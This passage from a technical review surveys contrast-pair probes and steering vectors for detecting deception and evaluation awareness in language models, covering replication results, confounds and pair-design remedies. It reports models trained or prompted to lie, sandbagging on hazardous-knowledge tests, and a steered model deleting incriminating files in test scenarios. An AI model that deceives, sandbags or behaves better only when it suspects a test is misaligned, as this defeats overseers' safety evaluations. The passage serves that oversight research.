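2. Group the pairs by these averages, which should separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.
3. Within each group, subtract the average activation of each side, which removes both the +1 and the −1.

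In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 94% and 85%, respectively.

The probe still depends on the prompt's wording after cluster normalization. Without normalization, accuracy on a set of true and false claims was 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. With normalization, it was 65% and 76%. The probe may be detecting what a simulated professor would say, in which case there is no distractor to remove. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had. Alice's stated opinion misled fewer probes, and the team could not reproduce the experiment about companies in any of the three models they tried.

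*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) helps explain why the probe tends to find prominent features. On five datasets where the full method worked well, average accuracy was 81% to 100% for probes trained with only the confidence loss, but only 60% to 70% for probes trained with only the consistency loss. The confidence loss is lower when probabilities are extreme, so training with it favors directions along which the activations vary a lot. The method's success therefore depends more on truth being the most prominent difference within the pairs than on the logic of negation.

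Schouten and Bloem replace the losses in Contrast-Consistent Search with a calculation that finds directions along which the two sides of a pair differ strongly relative to what they share. The calculation also indicates how many such directions there are. They found that the pairs did not isolate just one feature in the cases where Contrast-Consistent Search had been unreliable.

### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

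With labels, a researcher doesn't need to hope that the target is the most prominent feature. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to get labels for deception, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher inserts the same factual statement as the model's reply in two conversations. One conversation begins by telling the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other by telling it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell the two apart from the activations over all but the last five tokens of the reply. The remaining text might therefore end at "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false.

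The replies in the two conversations match word for word, and the label records only which instruction the model received. The model didn't write the reply and hasn't lied in either conversation. A probe could learn to recognize an intention to deceive, but it could also learn to recognize role-play or an unusual instruction.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calculates how often the instruction label agrees with whether the model actually lies, when both instructions are equally common:

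agreement = ½ × [(1 − lie rate after honest instruction) + lie rate after deceptive instruction]

If the model lies 5% of the time after the honest instruction and 75% after the deceptive one, the label for the instruction and the label for lying agree in 85% of cases. If the rates are 0% and 100%, the labels always agree, and we can't tell from the data which one the probe has learned. In one control, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no answer, so the two conditions did not differ in lying. The probes still distinguished the instructions.

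The wording of the instructions also affects a probe's performance more than anything else about its training. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a Gemma 2 model and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of factual statements. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But a probe that only recognized features of the instruction would also depend heavily on how the instruction is worded.

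The probe's mistakes suggest that it picks up something besides deception. The standard version often flagged harmless fiction. When the model was prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, the probe flagged a truthful answer about software problems as deceptive. On one set of questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

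A probe may transfer perfectly to a new subject without measuring the intended behavior. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All the lies came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template, as the paper acknowledges.

### A stress test with false beliefs

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of these confounds in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For each of 1,486 questions, each model wrote a true reply as an ordinary assistant and a false one in character, making 8,916 replies in all. One of the researchers checked the replies by hand.

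The study counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if the model is playing a role. The researchers argue that false replies can harm users whatever the model's reason for giving them.

In this dataset, the prompt alone reveals which replies are false, so the researchers made a second version in which both replies follow the character's prompt. A probe that relies only on the prompt can't separate the two replies, but a probe for truth should be able to.

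Three further datasets set truth against a possible confound:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, another wrong answer is more likely than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true reply is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

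The study tested eight earlier probes and a version of one that the researchers adapted to chat conversations. All are linear, so they differ mainly in their training data. The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true replies above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe's training data contrast | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
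|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
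| Honest and deceptive replies, read at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

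Most of the earlier probes scored well when each reply followed its own prompt, but several dropped below chance when both replies followed the character's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), dropped the most, with its AUROC falling from 0.901 to 0.328. When both replies followed the ordinary assistant prompt instead, its AUROC rose to 0.991. Inserting a reply that the model would not have written in that context therefore can't explain the failure by itself.

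On the compliance test, almost every earlier probe ranked false answers in the right format as more truthful than true answers in the wrong format. The only exception was the probe built from "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on persona belief. In Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a model may represent dishonesty as a kind of disobedience, because training teaches chatbots to be honest.

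Their new probe is trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Two thirds of the training data are true and false statements, half of them negated. The rest are questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labeled honest and "No" deceptive. The wrong answer follows the instruction and is over 99 times as likely as the right one, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth.

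These questions account for most of the improvement. Without them, a probe trained on the facts about cities and Spanish words scored 0.885 when both replies followed the character's prompt and 0.105 on compliance. Adding them raised these scores to 0.975 and 1.000.

The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are limited evidence, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those confounds. The results for the 15 characters are better evidence, since the training data contain no characters. The new probe also scored at least 0.900 on both versions of that dataset in two Gemma models. It performed worst on fictional worlds, and its score for a wizard from *Harry Potter* fell to 0.693 in Gemma 3.

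Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests, but only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt. The most reliable of the earlier probes in that setting was trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt. It scored 0.901 to 0.955 in the three models and beat the new probe in Gemma 3. Because its training pairs share a prompt, it can't learn to use the prompt as a shortcut.

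### When two labels always agree

The questions with a forced wrong answer are useful because truth and the expected answer disagree. Jayabahu studied what happens when the two agree in all of a probe's training data, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

The experiment is a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. Each conversation has its own code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

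With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. If a researcher trains one probe to read the true bit and another to read the prescribed answer, using only conversations with allies, both probes get identical labels and turn out the same. The researcher can't tell from the training data which of the two the probe measures.

With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Exchanging the two labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. For a probe trained on allies and tested on rivals:

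AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. When a truth probe scores below chance on a deceptive model, the score can be mistaken for evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

Jayabahu tested this on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, after training it with rewards until it gave every rival in the evaluation a false answer. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals across three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the true bit.

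In four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the mixed probe's direction and the first probe's was 0.53 to 0.59. It would be −1 if the mixed probe were the first one with its sign reversed. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on new conversations with allies, so the study doesn't establish that one probe works for both roles.

A probe trained on allies doesn't always track the prescribed answer. Two of the models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and in those models the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Perfect aliasing leaves open what the probe measures, so its behavior on rivals depends on the model and the details of training.

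Ordinary validation can't detect the problem. Jayabahu instructed a Llama model to deceive rivals and compared two probes on one version of its prompt. The first probe was trained on that version and the second on a different version. Both were 100% accurate on conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, the first had an AUROC for truth of 0.080 and the second had 0.986.

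Jayabahu acknowledges that the result of 0.006 versus 1.000 is limited because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples, the ally-trained probe had about 350, and the study didn't compare them with equal numbers. The result therefore shows that the true bit is recoverable, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels.

The prompt also states the secret, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it rather than anything the model computed. In a harder version, the model had to infer the secret bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe again reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models reliably deceived rivals in this version, so it doesn't replicate the main result.

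The experiment also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Another drawback of the remedy is that it requires labeled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving anyone.

### The case for deception probes

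Recognizing an instruction can't fully explain how well some deception probes transfer. According to Jayabahu, the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new strategic deception scenarios, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on tests.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%, but this headline result did not fully replicate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the code set the alarm threshold differently from how the paper described. Correcting this lowered detection on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC is unaffected because it does not depend on the threshold.

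*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) offers more support. Luikham gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scenarios that either told it to deceive or only gave it a reason to. The best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on uninstructed deception, and a probe trained on uninstructed deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception. The average activation differences for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 expected by chance, so they share a component that isn't just the instruction.

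The result also suggests that uninstructed deception makes better training data. An AI judge labeled it by reading the replies, so the labels didn't simply repeat the prompt. Instructed examples were much less useful for identifying the type of deception. A probe trained on them recognized only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions.

Transfer can vary even between similar targets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that one deception probe had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading tests, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on each target, using only 100 directions in the activations, scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. So the activations contained the information needed, but the original probe's direction didn't generalize.

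Cooney and colleagues found mixed results on newer models. They told 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts the models knew, and all four detectors they tested worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that each model's written reasoning contained the hidden belief.

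The probes did much worse on these trained liars. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the instruction-pair probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies classified correctly, and chance is 0.5. AUROC fell less, to 0.75 for both, so the probes could still partly separate lies from honest replies, but their thresholds no longer suited the new cases. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

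Natarajan and colleagues respond to such failures by arguing that deception is not a single thing to detect. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and recommend that organizations choose probes for the types that worry them most. Across ten datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they chose each probe using the same data they scored it on.

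They also generated scenarios in which the type of deception was known in advance. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types and was among the top three probes for 8 types. This is better evidence for specialized probes, but the prompts again included instructions on whether to deceive, so the label still coincides with an instruction.

When Cooney and colleagues trained the instruction-pair probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. They tested it on lies with many different motives, so the result is weak evidence about matching a probe to one type. A specialized probe still needs training data that separate deception from instructions, including cases where a model deceives without being told to and cases where it stays honest despite being told to deceive.

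## A worked case: removing a model's recognition that it is being tested

Researchers also use contrast pairs to detect, and then remove, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, or it might sandbag, deliberately doing badly to hide a dangerous ability.

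Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but over 80% of the time it wrote that it might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions that an outside evaluator declined to assess another leading model's alignment because that model's replies mentioned tests too often.

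To try to get around the problem, researchers build a steering vector from a model's activations on test-like prompts minus its activations on deployment-like prompts. They then subtract the vector while the model takes a test and check whether its behavior changes. The result is informative only if the vector represents recognition of tests and little else.

### What else the pairs contrast

Many probes compare benchmark questions with messages from real users. Benchmark questions are often formal, academic and multiple-choice, with one correct answer, while users tend to ask for advice, drafts or code in their own words.

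Short handwritten pairs avoid most of these differences but have others. Hua and colleagues wrote 16 such pairs for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), and Heidari and colleagues reuse them. Anthropic also uses pairs of single sentences. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues ask a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether it is aware of being evaluated and compare its activations at the two possible answers.

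| Test-like side | Deployment-like side | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Messages from real users | Format, formality, topic, length, a single correct answer |
| "You are talking to an AI evaluator" | "You are talking to a real user" | Machine or human partner |
| "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" | "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user" | Simulation, length |
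| "The following is a fictional scenario" | "The following is a real scenario" | Fiction |
| "Yes" to a question about being evaluated | "No" to the same question | Agreement |

Nguyen and colleagues used the answer letters A and B equally often, so the effect of the letter should cancel in the subtraction. But if "Yes" always means a test, as it does in their published example, the difference between agreeing and disagreeing would remain.

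### Format instead of context

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format and context separately. The study began with 1,076 questions from three benchmarks and 1,076 chat messages of similar length. Another model rewrote suitable chat messages as benchmark questions, for instance with four answer options. For tests without a benchmark format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark on conversation.

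The probes read the last token's activation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The standard probe learned from ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, and the paired probe learned from all four groups. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as evaluations:

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Opening lines of test dialogues | Chat messages | Chat messages in benchmark format |
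|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe responded to the benchmark format. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone without that format had almost no effect, so formality alone doesn't explain the result.

It is less clear that the paired probe follows the context. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four groups, so it could have learned to recognize where each prompt came from. The probe classified every first line of a dialogue as an evaluation, though such lines give a reader little reason to suspect a test. It could also have learned to distinguish original benchmark questions from questions that a model had rewritten.

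The probe that Nguyen and colleagues built from "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.816 at distinguishing prompts labeled as testing from those labeled as real use. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598. These earlier controls rule out length and special-character counts as full explanations, but not a benchmark-like layout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that user messages resembling math benchmark questions received test-like scores.

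The same weakness appears when researchers ask models directly whether a text comes from a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. The best AUROC was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts but 0.622 on Devbunova's four groups. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost chance.

### Model size and separate signals

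Larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models under 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the stated reasons. In the largest models that share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the purpose of the question.

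Because a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answer, Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few formatting cues and more on the whole text, although a concentrated signal need not come from formatting.

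In their experiments, steering also left much of the recognition in place. On 200 prompts that the models had classified as tests, steering changed an average of 27% of the answers to "deployment". Rewriting the prompts to remove test-like cues changed 48%, and doing both changed 71%. Steering alone changed about 40% in the two largest models but under 20% in the two smallest Gemma models.

Nayan and colleagues found only a weak relationship between model size and the ability to recognize tests, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Training models to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17.

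They also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models, and only 1 of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant: models that recognized tests better changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (a rank correlation of −0.79). How well a model recognized tests was not significantly correlated with how well a probe could distinguish tests from non-tests using the model's activations. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the comparison may have missed some moderate relationships.

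Within a single model, a probe's scores also correlate only weakly with what the model writes. Heidari and colleagues found probes with AUROCs above 0.7 in all six models they tested. But across 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, the probes' scores had rank correlations below 0.19 with how strongly the replies indicated awareness of a test. In four of the models, random directions did at least as well. The experiment had limited power to find a relationship, because all the prompts came from one benchmark and at least 93.9% of the replies gave no sign of awareness.

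### Steering open models

Nguyen and colleagues told their Llama model to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence in the prompt saying that the model was in deployment restored 83%.

They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into directions that people can often interpret. The best feature restored 25% of the lost accuracy, but a feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an irrelevant control, restored 21.8%. With four answer options, random guessing would get 25% of the questions right, which amounts to restoring 22% of the lost accuracy. General damage that made the answers random could therefore explain most of the apparent success.

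The failure of the probe's direction is also hard to interpret. The model was following an instruction to answer badly, so it didn't need to recognize that it was being tested. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it did not use this recognition when sandbagging.

Hua and colleagues trained models to behave differently in tests and in deployment, so the correct result of steering was known. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering produced the deployment behavior on prompts that would otherwise have triggered the test behavior, and vice versa. This shows that the method can work, but a difference deliberately trained into a model may be easier to steer than one that arises by itself.

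Steering doesn't always change behavior in the expected direction. When Nayan and colleagues steered three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward deployment, harmful requests succeeded less often, while steering toward evaluation made them succeed more often. The success rate changed by up to 7.5 percentage points, and random vectors had no such effect.

Telling a model that a grader would assess its response had lowered compliance with harmful requests by an average of 4.8 points across 35 models. The evaluation vector therefore does something different from telling a model that it is being tested. The vector may also encode that a situation is hypothetical, since a hypothetical framing raised compliance in some models.

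If suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't change its behavior, there may have been little recognition to remove. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing evaluation awareness hardly changed a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model's measured bias toward self-preservation. Steering toward awareness lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Without steering, only 0.8% of the model's reasoning contained words indicating awareness of a test.

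### Anthropic's experiments

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic separately subtracted ten features and four contrast-pair vectors. Each of the 14 subtractions made the model write less often that it was being tested. Some also raised the rate of misbehavior in the 100 scenarios from zero to between 1% and 5%, and the largest increase was to 8–9%. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering.

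Ten random features reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehavior. They are a good control for the ten chosen features because they had the same length. The four pair vectors varied in length, so the random features do not show what a disturbance of the same size as each one would do.

The increase also depended on the test. On 50 prompts that invited the model to sabotage research, misbehavior rose to a few percent, which is only one or a few cases. In scenarios involving financial crimes, it stayed at zero.

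Anthropic repeated the experiment on two later models with different vectors and controls:

| Model | Strength, relative to average activation size | Control | Effect on misbehavior in automated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.25, middle layer | Random features | Modest increase, with a similar but weaker effect from random features |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1, all layers | Vectors from unrelated sentence pairs | Moderate increase from one vector, with much smaller effects from the others and the controls |

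The controls for Opus 4.6 included pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These pairs resemble the real ones more than random features do, because they come from the same procedure and have a similar sentence structure. The one effective vector contrasted testing with ordinary conversation. Anthropic reports that it mainly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions.

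Misbehavior stayed near zero in three other tests of Opus 4.6, including one in which the model could commit blackmail. These results don't show how the model would behave if it believed the scenarios were real. In the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated written mentions of testing, but an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, still found signs of recognition in a fairly large share of the replies. After reviewing Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

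Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses contrast pairs only to measure recognition. Three probes could not distinguish real coding sessions from test scenarios built from them, but the model's own ratings did somewhat better. The ratings failed on invented scenarios in a working coding environment. Part of the disagreement between probes and ratings comes from authorship, because real transcripts scored higher on the probes when Sonnet 5 had not written them. Anthropic warns that the probes may encode spurious concepts.

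### Why misbehavior might rise

If misbehavior rises after the subtraction, there are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Control that could rule it out |
|---|---|
| The model no longer recognizes the test | A separate measure shows that recognition is unchanged |
| The vector weakened caution directly | Misbehavior doesn't rise in tasks that the model already takes for real use |
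| The vector damaged the model in general | Unrelated vectors of the same size cause more damage to its abilities but no misbehavior |

The random features are good evidence that general damage doesn't explain all the misbehavior in Sonnet 4.5, though it may explain some. In one steered reply, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which it rarely did when it misbehaved without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning.

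The results for Opus 4.5 are more ambiguous, because random features also increased misbehavior in the audits. But Anthropic found that steering did not significantly change the model's accuracy on biology questions, so any damage was not severe enough to affect every ability.

Loss of caution is harder to rule out. Anthropic argues that it is unlikely in Sonnet 4.5 because the pairs contain no references to good or bad behavior. This is weak evidence, since a vector can contain differences that aren't stated in the prompts. The model didn't misbehave in the financial crime scenarios, which is better evidence against a general loss of caution, although the model may have had a stronger tendency to refuse there.

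Steering can reduce refusals at least as much as it reduces signs that a model recognizes a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) subtracted a vector made from 16 contrast pairs while a model worked on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks. Refusals fell by about a quarter, from 31.0% to 23.1%, and mentions of testing fell by about a fifth, from 14.0% to 11.0%. Changing selected neurons instead reduced mentions of testing much more at a similar refusal rate. The drop in refusals may therefore have come from something in the vector other than test recognition.

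The most direct control would apply the same vector to tasks that the model already treats as real use. Suppose the subtraction raises misbehavior from 0% to 8% in tests and from 1% to 7% in the real-use tasks. The increases are 8 and 6 points, so only about 2 points are specific to tests. The other 6 must come from weaker caution or general damage, because the model did not recognize the real-use tasks as tests even before the subtraction.

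Anthropic's work on Opus 4.5 comes close to this control. The model rarely mentioned testing in evaluations of sycophancy and of its willingness to help deceive users. Several vectors still made its behavior worse, while others improved it. Random vectors sometimes had equally large effects. This suggests that the vectors changed more than the model's recognition that it was being tested, unless it recognized these tests without mentioning them.

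Researchers also disagree about whether fewer mentions of testing show that recognition has fallen. Hua argues that Anthropic should have steered Opus 4.5 until the mentions disappeared, because a vector made from contrasting prompts probably reduces written and unwritten recognition together. A commenter replied that steering might instead make the model less willing to say controversial things or less aware of what influences its decisions, so mentions could reach zero while recognition still affected its behavior. The activation oracle's results for Opus 4.6 partly support both views, since signs of unwritten recognition fell substantially but remained common.

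Recognition and caution may also be linked in the model itself. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may identify misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and may do the same in real use. If so, subtracting the recognition would remove a safeguard the model normally has, and the steered result would overstate how often the model misbehaves in deployment.

Steering could also signal to a model that it is being tested. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), specially trained models detected steering vectors for up to 95.5% of concepts outside their training data, with no false alarms in unsteered controls. The training did not help them resist the vectors. Researchers therefore can't assume that steering goes undetected, although the study doesn't show that ordinary models detect it.

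## Cleaner differences: pair design, projection and erasure

Many confounds in evaluation-awareness vectors come from how researchers wrote or collected the pairs. Better pairs can remove these confounds before the subtraction. If researchers can't make new pairs, they can try to remove the confounds from the difference afterward.

### Matching, crossing and randomizing

Matching gives both sides of each pair the same length, topic and format. Crossing goes further by combining every value of the target with every value of a confound, as in the factorial design from brain research.

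*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) applies crossing to probes for correct answers. The usual contrast compares correct answers that the model judges correct with wrong answers that it judges wrong, so it mixes correctness with the model's own judgment. A crossed design uses all four combinations. In these made-up activations, the first entry responds to correctness, the second to the model's judgment, and the third to the interaction between them:

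| Answer | Model's judgment | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | (1, 1.5, 0.5) |
| Correct | Wrong | (1, −1.5, −0.5) |
| Wrong | Correct | (−1, 1.5, −0.5) |
| Wrong | Wrong | (−1, −1.5, 0.5) |

The usual contrast is the first row minus the last, (2, 3, 0), which represents the model's judgment more than correctness. The crossed design compares correct and wrong answers separately for each judgment, which gives differences of (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1). Their average, (2, 0, 0), contains only correctness because the confound and the interaction cancel exactly. The interaction remains within each group.

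Real data rarely contain equal numbers of all four combinations. Averaging within each combination before combining the four averages prevents the common combinations from dominating. This doesn't help if a combination is missing, as one nearly was for the Llama model that misjudged only 2 of 500 entailment questions. Researchers may then have to create the missing cases, as von Klinski and colleagues did when they told models to give wrong answers to simple questions.

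Each additional two-valued confound doubles the number of combinations, so a target and five confounds need 64 combinations. A practical compromise is to cross the most worrying confounds and randomize others, such as the answer codes and the order of the options. With 100 pairs and random letters, the typical imbalance is about 0.1. If the letter raises the measurement by 1.5, as in the earlier example, the typical error is 0.15, compared with 0.9 when the letter A marked 80% of the sycophantic answers.

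Researchers can randomize only the features they can assign independently of the target. For example, they can put a flattering answer under any letter, but they may not be able to make it sound neutral. They also can't match or cross a confound they haven't noticed.

A crossed design requires a crossed analysis. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) combines six wordings for the evaluation side of a contrast with six for the deployment side. Treating the 36 combinations as independent prompts raises the reliability coefficient from 0.257 to 0.629. The higher figure is too optimistic because there are only 12 different wordings, and each appears in six combinations. The evaluation wordings also caused more of the variation than the deployment wordings, so adding new evaluation wordings may be more useful.

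### Pairs rewritten by a language model

A quick way to produce matched pairs is to have a language model rewrite each text to add or remove the target, with instructions to change nothing else. But the model may also correct typos or change the tone, and these changes are confounds because they affect only the rewritten texts.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, which made the reward model seem to penalize the initial vowel. In one pair, the original had a reward of −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6.

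Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. When GPT-4o changed the rewritten review back to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. The comparison between the first and second rewrites therefore gives the vowel an effect of zero, which is what one would expect. In general:

original − first rewrite = target effect − rewriting effect

second rewrite − first rewrite = target effect

The rewriting effect cancels in the second line because the model rewrote both texts. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

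In several leading reward models, a simple comparison of long and short replies gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than the double rewrite did.

The method assumes that rewriting causes the same unintended changes in both directions, and that their effects and the target's are additive. Suppose a model adds exclamation marks when it makes a reply sycophantic and removes them when it makes one plain. The two rewrites then differ in punctuation as well as sycophancy, so the confound remains.

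If only the target changed, the original and the second rewrite should match, so comparing them is a useful check. But this check can miss the exclamation marks, because the second rewrite puts back what the first removed. Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite on reward models and a sentiment classifier, so its value for steering vectors is still unproven.

### Projecting out a confound

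If a researcher knows a confound's direction, projection can remove it from a finished steering vector. For a vector v and a confound direction u of length one, the cleaned vector is:

v − (v · u) × u

Suppose the steering vector is (2, 3) and the answer letter has the direction (0, 1). The dot product is 3, so projection subtracts (0, 3) and leaves (2, 0). Orthogonal negative guidance for images uses the same operation.

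Projection also removes part of the target if the two directions overlap. If the letter's direction were (0.6, 0.8), projection would turn a pure target vector of (2, 0) into (1.28, −0.96), which is shorter and points in a different direction.

Contrastive Covariance Subspaces, a steering method from 2026, uses projection without needing to know the confound's direction. Instead, it needs examples of several other concepts. It keeps the directions along which the target's activations vary more than those of the other concepts:

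1. Average the activations over all the tokens of each prompt.
2. Average the results for each concept, then average these concept averages to get a grand mean.
3. Subtract the grand mean from the target's average. This gives the uncorrected steering vector.
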